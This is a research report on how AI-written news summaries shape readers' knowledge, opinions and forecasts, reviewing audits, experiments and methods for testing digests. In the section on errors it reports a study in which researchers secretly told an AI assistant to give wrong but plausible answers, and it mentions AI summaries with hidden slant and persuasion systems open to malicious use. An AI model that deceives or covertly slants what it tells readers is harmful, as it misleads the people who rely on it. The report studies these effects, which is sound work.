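Readers may not notice that a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), 278 people saw product reviews and an AI summary of them. They ranked the summary below the reviews and said they would side with the reviews if the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it as such, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Negative summaries moved opinions more than positive ones. *First Impressions* points out that confidence scores and AI labels are meant to reduce excessive trust, but these readers were influenced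 even though they were already skeptical.

An AI summary can slant a text even when no one asks it to. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment with 70 people in which 84% said they would buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the original. One explanation the researchers offered is that language models concentrate on the beginning of a text. If so, a summary of a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints would leave out the complaints. News articles often put the main event first and the doubts and qualifications lower down, so the same tendency would make news summaries sound too certain. This is a guess, since the experiment did not test news summaries.

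### Better recall and shifted opinions

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn more facts about history from AI summaries or from human writing. In the first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a blog post by experts or in a GPT-4o summary of about the same length. In the second, about 1,900 people read about both the strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. They read either Wikipedia's accounts, ordinary GPT-4o summaries, or GPT-4o summaries with a liberal or conservative slant.

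In both experiments, readers of the ordinary AI summary answered more factual questions correctly than readers of the human-written Wikipedia text, by 0.48 standard deviations. The typical reader of the AI summary therefore scored higher than about two thirds of the Wikipedia readers. Telling people that a text was AI-generated made no significant difference. The slanted summaries also led to higher scores than Wikipedia, with the conservative one slightly ahead of the others.

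The first experiment gave the AI an advantage, because the researchers included the test questions and their answers in its instructions. The second was fairer because its questions were about facts that appeared in all the texts. Karell and colleagues suggest that AI summaries are easier to read, and the ones they used had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia articles. Participants answered immediately after reading, so the results don't show what they would have remembered a week later.

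The same reading also moved opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a companion paper by the same team, apparently about the same participants. After reading, participants gave their views on whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. Their answers averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the ordinary AI summary, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The liberal summaries moved readers of all political views in a liberal direction, while the conservative summaries mainly moved readers who were already conservative.

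The researchers take the gap between 3.47 and 3.57 as evidence of a hidden liberal bias in GPT-4o. But everyone read one of the four texts, so there was no comparison group that read nothing. The gap could equally come from a slight conservative slant in the two Wikipedia articles, or from differences in emphasis that nobody would call bias. It is also small, at 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Karell, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they deliberately chose obscure events and would probably have found no effect with a familiar one such as the September 11 attacks.

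A digest can therefore improve its readers' knowledge and shift their opinions at the same time. A publisher who tested readers only with a factual quiz would rate the slanted summaries above Wikipedia.

Readers may also recall a summary well without having learned the subject thoroughly. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes experiments in which people learned about a subject, such as how to live more healthily, and then wrote advice on it. Those who used AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice than those who searched the web and read the sites. The web searchers' advice was longer, had more original content and varied more from person to person.

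These results can both be right. In the history experiments, everyone read texts of similar length, and the AI-written ones were easier to absorb. In the advice experiments, the summary replaced a search through several websites. So a digest's effect on readers' knowledge may depend on whether they would otherwise have read one article, several or none. It also matters that the advice was more similar, because people who think alike tend to make the same mistakes, so the average of their forecasts is less accurate.

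### How often the text is wrong

Three audits from 2026 checked AI summaries against their sources.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April, they ran 55,393 trending searches and got an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, disagreed with one another on 1.4% and did not mention 7.0%.

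An unsupported claim may still be true. The researchers did not collect cited pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Some other apparent errors were weather forecasts that changed before the researchers saved the page. The overviews did somewhat better than average on subjects a news digest would cover, with 94% of claims supported in politics and 91% in business and finance.

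Another audit of the same Google feature found much weaker support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 overviews on medical questions and estimated that the cited text supported only 56.7% of checkable statements, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A fifth of all statements were factual but had no citation. Yet in the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, health had the highest support of any subject, at 95%.

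The third audit is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), the study of browser summaries mentioned at the beginning of this report. On average, the original article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 14.7%. Microsoft's Edge did best, with 88% of sentences supported, and Google's Chrome worst, with 77%.

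| Audit | What it checked | Checked against | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Single claims in AI Overviews | All pages the overview cites | 89% |
| Xia and colleagues | Whole sentences in browser summaries | The one article summarized | 83% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Cited statements in medical AI Overviews | The text cited for the statement | 57% |

Much of the variation probably comes from the standard each audit applied. A claim is more likely to be supported when it is checked against all the pages an overview cites (typically eight) than against one. A sentence is also less likely to be fully supported than a single claim, because it may contain several. If a sentence makes two claims and each has a 91% chance of being supported, both will be supported only 83% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. Browser summaries, at 83%, and AI Overviews,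 at 89%, could therefore be equally accurate. The medical audit also used different questions and a different checking model that was stricter than human checkers, although the 57% figure allows for that strictness.

Serious errors were rarer than these percentages might suggest. Xia and colleagues read 880 of the sentences themselves and found that most of the problems were loose wording or added background that tended to be true. Fewer than one sentence in a hundred was made up. But an AI Overview that contradicts its own source looks like any other, so readers can seldom spot the error without checking the source, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

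### What errors do to readers' beliefs

Absurd errors probably do little harm to beliefs. According to the OECD's *TikTok Scales Back AI Video Summaries After Generating Bizarre Errors* (2026), TikTok limited an experimental feature after it described the dancer Charli D'Amelio as a "collection of blueberries," which probably nobody believed. Plausible errors are more dangerous. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), about 900 people answered questions about videos. Help from an honest AI assistant made their answers more accurate. When the researchers secretly told the assistant to give wrong but believable answers, accuracy fell by up to 32%, but participants' confidence in their answers did not change.

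That assistant was trying to mislead people, so the experiment shows how much harm plausible errors can do, not how much ordinary summaries do. The rate-cut example gives a rough idea of the harm from ordinary errors. Weak jobs data come before 39 of every 100 meetings, and the right probability of a cut is then 46%. Better data come before the other 61, 12 of which end in a cut, so the right probability is then about 20%. A reader who starts at 30% and always learns correctly which kind of data came out gains 0.017 per meeting on average.

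The digest could sometimes report weak data as good or good data as weak, and the reader could believe it. A reader who moves to 46% when 20% is right loses 0.059 compared with staying at 30%. The table shows the average gain for different error rates.

| Share of reports reversed | Reader's average gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.017 |
| 2.7% | 0.015 |
| 11% | 0.009 |
| 24% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.004 |

The 2.7% is the share of claims in AI Overviews that a cited page contradicted. At that rate, errors would cancel about a tenth of readers' gain. At 11%, the share of unsupported claims, they would cancel nearly half, but that estimate is too pessimistic because few unsupported claims reverse the main point of a story. In this example, a digest that makes occasional mistakes can still do its readers considerable good.

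### What a summary leaves out

Omissions can do more damage than errors. Suppose ten separate minor reports bear on the rate decision. Five make a cut more likely, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and five make it less likely by the same factor. They cancel out, so a reader who puts the chance of a cut at 30% should stay there. A digest that accurately reports only the first five will move the reader to 52%, since 1.2⁵ is about 2.5. The expected loss is 0.047, nearly three times the average gain from the accurate jobs reports.

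None of the three support rates would reveal omissions, because each audit checked the summary's claims against the source. To find omissions, an auditor would have to list what matters in the source and look for it in the summary. (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's "omitted" category refers to claims that the cited pages don't mention, not to facts the overview leaves out.) The one-sided summaries about raw milk and fluoridation could have scored well on any of these audits, since all their material came from the search results.

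Summaries can also change an article's tone. Xia and colleagues compared the tone of each article with that of its summaries. The summaries were calmer for 56% of the articles that expressed anger and 21% of those that expressed fear. They removed clickbait or sensationalism from 87% of the articles that had it. They seldom introduced political bias or anger, but they introduced fear for 12% of the articles that had expressed none.

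Whether a calmer tone improves forecasts depends on the news. People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so removing the drama from a minor story should help, but removing it from a report about a bank close to collapse could make readers underreact even more. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that journalists use tone and emphasis to convey how important and urgent events are. An ideal digest would use an alarming tone when the evidence was alarming, but the browsers seem to have toned down articles fairly generally.

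About 41% of articles favorable to Republicans got more neutral AI summaries, compared with 23% of articles hostile to them. The pattern appeared in all three browsers and was strongest in Edge. The researchers suggest that favorable and hostile articles may differ in how they express opinions, so the gap need not mean that the AI is biased toward one party. A reader who saw only the summaries would still get a different balance of opinion from a reader of the originals. The audit looked only at texts, and nobody has yet measured whether this difference changes what readers believe.

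### Rewriting headlines to remove bias

A publisher could try to remove slant. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, took the ten opinion headlines from the liberal outlet MSNBC that conservatives had trusted least in a pilot test. In the first of two experiments, the AI model o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones, and 176 Republicans rated a mixture of original and altered headlines. The second experiment included liberals as well, and the model could also rephrase whole sentences.

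One original headline was "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate." In the first experiment's version, "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission." In the second experiment's version, "new attack" became "recent stance," and "is a license to discriminate" became "viewed as permitting discrimination."

Changing single words had no effect on how trustworthy or complete conservatives found the headlines, or on how willing they were to consider the opinion. Other conservatives, who saw the two versions side by side, rated the milder one as slightly less biased (59 versus 63 on a 100-point scale). The deeper rewriting improved conservatives' ratings of trustworthiness, completeness and willingness to consider the opinion, and liberals did not react against it.

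Higher trust is an improvement only if the headline deserves it. The deeper rewriting also changed how certain the headline sounded, because "is a license to discriminate" presents a claim as fact and "viewed as" attributes it to somebody. A reader who wants to predict whether employers will discriminate more should respond differently to the two. In the second experiment, the model was told to match "a conservative communication style," so the result partly reflects writing for a particular audience. If a digest tailored headlines this way for every reader, everyone might trust it even though it described the same event to them with different degrees of certainty.

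Publishers also can't rely on AI to predict which rewriting will work. Feroz and Kunst had six models simulate participants with the same ages, politics and other traits as the real ones. In the first experiment, the simulated readers responded clearly to the word changes that real readers had ignored. In the second, the simulations mostly got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated some of them, and three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike the new headlines.

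### When the AI already knows the answer

The strongest evidence here that AI text can make beliefs more accurate concerns already settled facts. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people took part in a small online network around the 2024 US election. They rated how much they believed objectively true or false political statements on subjects such as immigration and inflation. The control group then saw three other people's ratings and reasons. The treatment group saw two people's responses and a message from GPT-4o-mini, which drew on news articles and was tailored to the reader's preferred news sources and style of argument. Everyone could then change their rating.

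Both groups moved toward the truth on the five-point scale, by 0.10 points on average without the AI and 0.35 with it. The result held for true and false statements and across demographic groups. When participants chose whose responses to see next, 70% of those with an AI in their network followed it at least once. The people they chose also had more accurate beliefs than the people the control group chose.

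The AI had a large advantage because the researchers had told it whether each statement was true. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people of the right answer when it has been given that answer. It can't show whether tailoring the messages mattered, since no group received the same information in a standard form. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar system could be used maliciously to spread false beliefs.

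How often would such an AI have to be right for its readers to benefit? Suppose a reader's probability for a true-or-false statement is *e* away from the correct answer. The AI moves it by *d* toward the truth when right and by *d* away from it when wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the reader's expected gain is

2ed(2a − 1) − d²

which is positive only if *a* is greater than ½ + d/4e. The AI in the network experiment added 0.25 points to the shift, about 6% of the length of the scale. For a reader who starts at 50%, an AI with that much influence needs to be right just over 53% of the time. One that moves the same reader by 40 points needs to be right 70% of the time. The more persuasive a digest is, the more accurate it has to be.

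This assumes that readers respond equally to right and wrong messages. They may resist some of the wrong ones, especially on subjects they know well, but the people who received believable wrong answers about videos showed little resistance.

### From settled facts to forecasts

Experiments on settled facts are relevant to forecasts because forecasts depend on facts. A reader who wrongly believes that employers added many jobs last month will misjudge the chance of a rate cut. In these studies, people take in accurate information from AI text, even from a short message and even when they suspect that a machine wrote it, but they also take in false information. If readers had ignored the AI on plain matters of fact, we would have little reason to expect a digest to improve their forecasts.

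For a settled fact, the right answer is at one end of the probability scale. Someone who is 60% sure of a true statement becomes more accurate with every step toward 100%, so they can't overshoot. The right probability for a future event is usually somewhere between 0% and 100%, so a reader can overshoot it. A persuasive text that reliably moved people toward the truth about last year's inflation could therefore make them overconfident about next year's. Proma and colleagues' main measure, the average shift toward the truth, would miss this problem because nobody in their experiment could overshoot.

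The publisher of a digest also can't give the AI the right answer in advance. An editor can check last month's unemployment rate before the digest goes out, but next month's rate isn't known yet, so the editor can only check whether the facts are correct, whether important ones are missing and whether the wording suits the strength of the evidence.

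## Can a digest be judged before the outcomes are known?

A publisher may have to wait two years to learn whether a digest improved its readers' forecasts about an election or a war, and by then a different AI system will probably be writing the digest. Researchers can get earlier, less certain answers by checking whether readers change their minds more than they would if they updated well, comparing readers' forecasts with a later market price, or calculating how much someone who used the digest perfectly could learn from it.

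### Do readers change their minds too much?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposes a test that requires only a record of someone's changing probabilities. The researcher doesn't need to know what news the person saw or how informative it was.

*Belief movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. The *uncertainty* of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. *Uncertainty reduction* is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. For someone who starts with a sound prior and updates by Bayes' rule, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average.

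To see why, take a single change from p to q. The difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

People who update correctly can't predict which way their estimate will move next, because if they expected tomorrow's news to raise it, they should have raised it today. So for any given p, the average q equals p, and the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later step, and so for the whole path.

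In the rate-cut example, a reader who starts at 30% moves to 46% after weak jobs data, which come before 39 of every 100 meetings, and to about 20% after better data. Uncertainty starts at 0.21, rises to 0.248 after weak data and falls to 0.158 after better data. The average squared change in belief, the average drop in uncertainty and the average gain in accuracy are all 0.017.

Now suppose a reader of a daily digest goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, and up to 70% again.

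| Step | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 70% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Whole path | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

This reader's belief moved three times as much as the reduction in uncertainty justifies, and all the excess comes from the fall back to 50%. If 70% had been the right response to the first day's news, later news would sometimes have raised the reader's estimate and sometimes lowered it, but the average would have stayed at 70%. Readers who keep returning to 50% therefore probably had no good reason to move away from it.

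If many readers of a digest show paths like this across many questions, and similar people without the digest don't, the digest is making its readers overreact. They may be exaggerating each day's news or forgetting what they knew the day before. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, people who treated evidence as 25% stronger than it was (in log odds) moved 27% too much. People who gave their prior only 85% of its proper weight moved 66% too much.

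### Why one path proves nothing

News sometimes points one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, so even a perfect reader's beliefs will occasionally reverse direction. Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of total movement, the sum of squared changes in belief, above about 2.07. Since a 20-point change adds only 0.04, one reader would have to make about 52 such changes before the sequence of beliefs alone was good evidence of a problem. No single reader's sequence can show that they move too little, because a perfect reader may also approach certainty in many tiny steps.

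Averaging over many paths makes the test much more sensitive. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 25 paths like the one in the table. The paths should come from questions about separate events, as with scoring against outcomes.

People also revise their beliefs too much without a digest. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that belief movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. Volunteers who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. Excess movement of 20% among a digest's readers would therefore not be evidence that the digest caused it.

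Noisy answers also inflate movement. A reader whose real belief is steady may say 45% one day and 55% the next. If the typical error in an answer is σ, each step adds 2σ² to the measured movement, while the measured uncertainty reduction stays the same on average. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) derives the same term for AI agents. With a typical error of five percentage points, four weeks of daily changes would add 0.14, which is more than half the total movement expected of a perfect reader who starts at 50% and follows a question until it resolves.

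The test works for any interval between answers, so asking weekly is better and would add only 0.02 over the same four weeks. Researchers can also ask some readers twice on the same day. If no news arrives in between and readers don't simply repeat their first answer, the average squared gap between the two answers estimates 2σ², which researchers can subtract.

### What the movement test gets wrong

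A useful digest can fail the test if its readers start with bad priors. Suppose readers are 90% sure of events that happen 60% of the time, and a digest brings them down to 60%. Their movement is 0.09, but their uncertainty rises by 0.15, so their excess movement is 0.24. This looks like extreme overreaction, although their expected Brier score has improved by 0.09. Leaving out each reader's first update would partly solve the problem.

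The same difficulty affects the most striking result from the test. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) surveyed 2,459 Americans every four months about how likely they thought various wage offers were. Movement was more than five times the uncertainty reduction. Brown and Chan conclude that people overreact to news about wages, and their simulations suggest that noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. But they acknowledge that people with wrong priors can fail the test even if they update perfectly.

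Passing the test doesn't show accuracy either. Readers who ignore a digest pass automatically, because their movement and reduction are both zero. Readers who believe a digest that invents plausible news also pass. If a digest reports weak jobs data before 39 meetings in 100, chosen at random, and better data before the rest, readers who trust it will make the same moves as readers of an honest digest. They will pass with the same movement and reduction, both 0.017, but their accuracy will fall by 0.017 instead of rising by that amount. The test also can't detect a mistake in any update that starts at exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

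There is some evidence that AI models are worse forecasters when they fail a similar test. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model's initial probability predicted how that probability would change as the model reasoned. (A martingale is a sequence whose next change averages zero, whatever has happened so far.) In 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, models that reasoned step by step drifted toward the side they already favored. On forecasting questions, more predictable changes went with worse Brier scores. But even models with no predictable drift did only slightly better than answering 50% to every question, and the study did not establish the same link for predictions about which papers a conference would accept. Nobody seems to have checked whether digest readers who fail such tests are less accurate.

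### Using a later market price

While a question is open, a researcher can put a market price or crowd forecast, *c*, in place of the outcome in the formula for the accuracy gain:

interim gain = (p − c)² − (q − c)²

Yuan and colleagues apply a similar formula to AI models, but they compare each forecast with the Metaculus crowd's forecast on the same date, so the benchmark changes between the first forecast and the second.

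The main advantage of the interim gain is precision. For the reader who moves from 30% to 46%, the gain measured against the actual outcome typically varies by 0.16 from one case to the next, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1. The interim gain varies by only 0.016 if the market price is typically within five points of the true chance. A researcher using the interim gain would then need about a hundredth as many questions to reduce this kind of noise to the same level.

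The danger is bias. If *t* is the true chance, then

interim gain − expected accuracy gain = 2(q − p)(c − t)

The price can be wrong without biasing the average, as long as its errors are unrelated to how the digest moved its readers. The measure fails if the price is wrong in the same direction as the readers. This could happen if traders and the digest relied on the same mistaken report, or if traders read the digest.

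Suppose a digest exaggerates the jobs data and moves readers from 30% to 70%, when 46% is right. Their expected score worsens by 0.032. But if enough traders read the same digest to push the price up to 65%, the interim gain is +0.12, so the harmful digest appears very successful. A small newsletter will hardly influence a large market, but a digest that reaches millions might move prices, especially on questions with little trading.

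Comparing readers' beliefs with a price from several weeks later reduces this risk, because the digest's influence has had time to fade. Later news will also have moved the price, but if traders use news well, this adds noise without bias. Sports markets come close to this. Augenblick and Rabin found that movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by only 4.6% across about 286,000 events on the betting exchange Betfair, and by 1.2% after they removed the smallest trades.

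Good calibration, which Yuan and colleagues give as one reason for using the Metaculus crowd, doesn't guarantee that a crowd's weekly changes in forecast are the right size. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of news. This person can change their mind far too much and still be perfectly calibrated, because each forecast is right given that one piece.

A crowd's average can also be systematically too close to 50%. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that scoring forecasts against a crowd-based substitute for the outcome reflects their accuracy only if the substitute is unbiased. It cites a recommendation by Witkowski and colleagues to move the average closer to 0% or 100% before using it.

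Researchers shouldn't pay readers for how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), such payments can encourage honesty if people think the combined forecast is better than their own and everyone else is honest, but in theory they don't guarantee it. If the crowd forecast is a public market price, readers can look it up and copy it. It would be safer to base payment on the eventual outcomes and use the market price only for interim analysis.

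### What could an ideal reader learn?

A digest may fail because it contains little useful information, because its readers already know what it contains, or because they don't use it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to separate these causes. They developed it for explanations of AI predictions, but it also suits digests.

The researcher starts with an *ideal reader*, who knows how often each outcome has followed each kind of news and updates by Bayes' rule. The ideal reader's improvement over the base rate is the most anyone could gain from the information. The researcher then calculates how much of this improvement people's unaided answers lack, and finally measures how much people gain in practice.

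Suppose rate decisions depend on jobs and inflation, and the last 100 meetings went as follows.

| Jobs data | Inflation | Meetings | Cuts | Chance of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Low | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Weak | High | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Good | Low | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Good | High | 45 | 4 | 9% |

The ideal reader who knows only the base rate of 30% expects a Brier score of 0.210. Knowing the jobs data improves it to 0.193, and knowing both improves it to 0.145. The next table shows the most that each of three possible digests could improve a reader's score.

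| What the digest reports | For a reader who knows neither | For a reader who knows the jobs data |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs data only | 0.017 | 0 |
| Inflation only | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Both | 0.065 | 0.048 |

If a reader has already taken the jobs data fully into account, a digest about inflation alone is as valuable to them as one that covers both.

The last quantity is how much of the information readers use. Suppose readers who know the jobs data always move halfway from their old belief to the ideal one after reading about inflation. In a month with weak jobs data and low inflation, they move from 46% to 63%, while the ideal is 80%. Averaged over all four combinations, they gain 0.036 of the available 0.048. The researcher can calculate this before the next meeting because the ideal probabilities come from past meetings.

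This method needs outcomes, but they can come from past cases. It suits interest rates, elections and company results better than a new kind of war, for which there may be no comparable cases. Another problem is that every news article is different, so an "ideal" reader with enough detail about each past case would seem to have predicted every outcome perfectly. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar cases and checking the groups on new data.

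They also prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal user who already has all the information used to produce it. By the same reasoning, a summary can't help an ideal reader who has read all its sources, so its value lies in helping people who haven't read them or haven't seen what follows from them.

Where past cases are scarce, a strong AI forecaster could stand in for the ideal reader. A publisher could have it forecast from the full articles and, separately, from the digest, averaging many runs of each to reduce noise. A large gap between the two averages would suggest that the digest had lost or distorted something important. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) takes a related approach to financial texts, examining which evidence relevant to a decision survives an AI summary. According to the paper, researchers usually judge shortened text by its quality or the quality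 of later work based on it, without checking whether it still supports the same decision as the source.

### How much do people use?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers calculated what an ideal reader could learn from the people's answers, the AI's predictions and seven features of each video, such as blurriness. On their own, the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the total value, people's unaided answers about 15%, and their answers after seeing the AI's prediction about 30%.

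So even when people could see the prediction, their answers contained less than half of its useful information. Poor calibration can't explain this loss, because the ideal reader corrects for it.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same data, found that a flickering face was the clue unaided people most failed to use, while the AI used it well. Seeing the AI's prediction helped people only partly. This suggests that a digest that prints a probability should also name the main evidence behind it.

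The 2025 paper also reports a new experiment in which 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so people could make little sense of them. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both AIs had an average error of about 14%.

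Seeing the first AI's estimates reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. When the screen also highlighted the facts through which the AI added information people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 points for the first AI and 5.3 for the second. Guo and colleagues built the first AI's advantage into the experiment as a proof of concept, so the result doesn't show what is typical. It does support the idea of marking the items in a digest that are new to readers, because two equally accurate digests may differ in how much they add.

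Researchers can sometimes predict that a decision aid won't help before testing it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, using an AI's prediction and various explanations of it. Almost none of the explanations contained useful information missing from people's unaided answers, and none changed accuracy by more than two percentage points. A publisher could likewise collect readers' forecasts before writing a digest, find out what information the forecasts lack, and include it.

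But a gain in accuracy doesn't prove people used the information in an aid. In a second reanalyzed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by seven. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, but they may have made people more willing to follow the AI, which would have helped if the AI was usually right.

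### Do readers know what helps them?

Readers' ratings of how helpful a digest was are a poor guide to accuracy, though they are much easier to collect than any of these calculations are to do. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluated information with the help of AI advice in eight styles, then ranked the styles. The "Oracle" style improved accuracy most but ranked in the middle, while the favorite, "Alternative Framing," produced no reliable improvement. Users in Ming's pilot also disliked the model that withheld answers, although those who reasoned with it forecast well.

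Readers may also rate a digest more highly because it agrees with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which people favored AI responses that matched their own opinions, even when those responses were no more truthful. A publisher who adjusted a digest to maximize its ratings could therefore confirm what readers already believe. This would be hard to detect with the movement test, since readers whose beliefs never change always pass it.

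People respond to an AI's record when they have experienced it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants that had been helpful on earlier questions were more persuasive than those that had been unhelpful, but assistants could also persuade people of false answers. Someone who reads a digest's forecasts about next year's election can't check them against the results for months, so early ratings are likely to depend more on whether the digest was clear, quick and agreeable to read.

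## How should a trial of a news digest be designed?

A direct test would give some readers a digest with suggested updates, give other readers something else, and score everyone's forecasts once the outcomes were known. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Some similar experiments didn't score forecasts. In one that LeCompte summarizes for investors, business students read news articles with or without an AI summary, and the researchers tested what the students remembered.

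### The nearest existing trial

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports a large trial for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. (This is a different Benjamin from the one who surveyed errors in updating.) From April to November 2019, people recruited online forecast the answers to 398 questions about politics, economics, health and other subjects, and could revise their forecasts at any time.

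The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three groups. All three could see relevant news articles and, for 177 of the questions, a chart of past figures. Two of the groups also saw a statistical forecast that extended the chart, and one of those could adjust it. A separate control group of 538 people used a different website with no charts or machine forecasts. The scores below are Brier scores, where lower is better, rescaled so that the scores on each question have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

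| Group | Average score | Score that the best quarter reached or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| News articles and charts | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| The same, plus a machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| The same, plus an adjustable machine forecast | 0.002 | −0.508 |

People with news articles and charts did slightly worse than the control group, but the two groups also used different websites. The three randomly assigned groups allow a cleaner comparison. Among them, the ordinary machine forecast barely improved the average, by 0.012 standard deviations.

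It is safer to judge forecasters' skill on a separate set of questions from those used to measure the effect of machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues base their conclusion that machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters on the best quarter of scores, which was better with them. That isn't convincing on its own, because scores were also more spread out in the group with the ordinary machine forecast (a standard deviation of 1.14, against 0.99 with charts alone), and more spread makes the best quarter look better even if nobody has become more skilled. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) used separate questions to judge skill in an earlier season of the same program, and found that only the better forecasters relied more on the machine when it was likely to be right.

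The machine forecasts in these trials were extrapolated from past figures, so the trials don't show how people would use an AI's interpretation of the news. But they show that researchers can keep hundreds of people forecasting hundreds of real questions for months.

### Seven groups

A trial of a digest could randomly assign readers to seven groups that all answer the same questions. Five groups would read an identical summary, and four of those would also see one extra line. In the rate-cut example, the groups would look like this.

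| Group | Extra line | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | – | Its own first answers | Thinking again, and news from elsewhere |
| Source articles | – | No news | The value of the news |
| Plain summary | – | Source articles | What condensing adds or loses |
| Direction | "This makes a cut more likely" | Plain summary | Knowing which way to move |
| Strength | "This doubles the odds of a cut" | Direction | Knowing how strong the evidence is |
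| Target | "A cut is now 46% likely" | Strength | Getting the AI's conclusion instead of the strength of the evidence |
| Altered target | "A cut is now 61% likely" | Target | The pull of the number itself |

The most important comparison for a publisher may be between the digest it plans to sell and no news. Readers in the no-news group should spend a similar time on an unrelated text, so that they don't answer faster. They may still see headlines elsewhere, but random assignment should make the number about equal across groups.

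Readers who see strengths need a short explanation of odds, and every other group should get it too. Otherwise, the researcher couldn't tell whether the explanation or the printed strengths had helped. In the IARPA trial, about half an hour of forecasting training improved accuracy by 0.56 standard deviations, far more than any of the differences in the table of scores.

The researcher must also decide whether to correct the AI's mistakes. In the audit by Xia and colleagues, 2.5% of sentences contradicted the source. At that rate, if such errors are independent, about 22% of ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one. A trial meant to compare directions, strengths and targets should use corrected summaries, but a trial of a product should leave the mistakes in, since the product's readers will see them.

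For the altered group, the computer could randomly add 15 points to the AI's number or subtract 15, so that 46% appears as either 61% or 31%. Comparing readers who saw 61% with those who saw 31% measures how much the number changes readers' answers when the evidence is the same. If their final answers differ by 12 points, the number has a weight of 12/30, or 0.4. The alterations push these readers' answers six points too high or too low, which worsens their Brier score by an average of 0.06², or 0.0036. This harm is small but deliberate, so the researcher should leave out questions about health, personal finances and how to vote.

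The debriefing should come at the end of the same session and show each altered number beside the original. Readers who have learned about the alterations will be suspicious of later digests, so this group needs new people for each session. The consent form can warn readers in every group that some of the information may be inaccurate. The warning might lower trust a little, but it will do so equally across the groups.

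### Choosing questions before the news arrives

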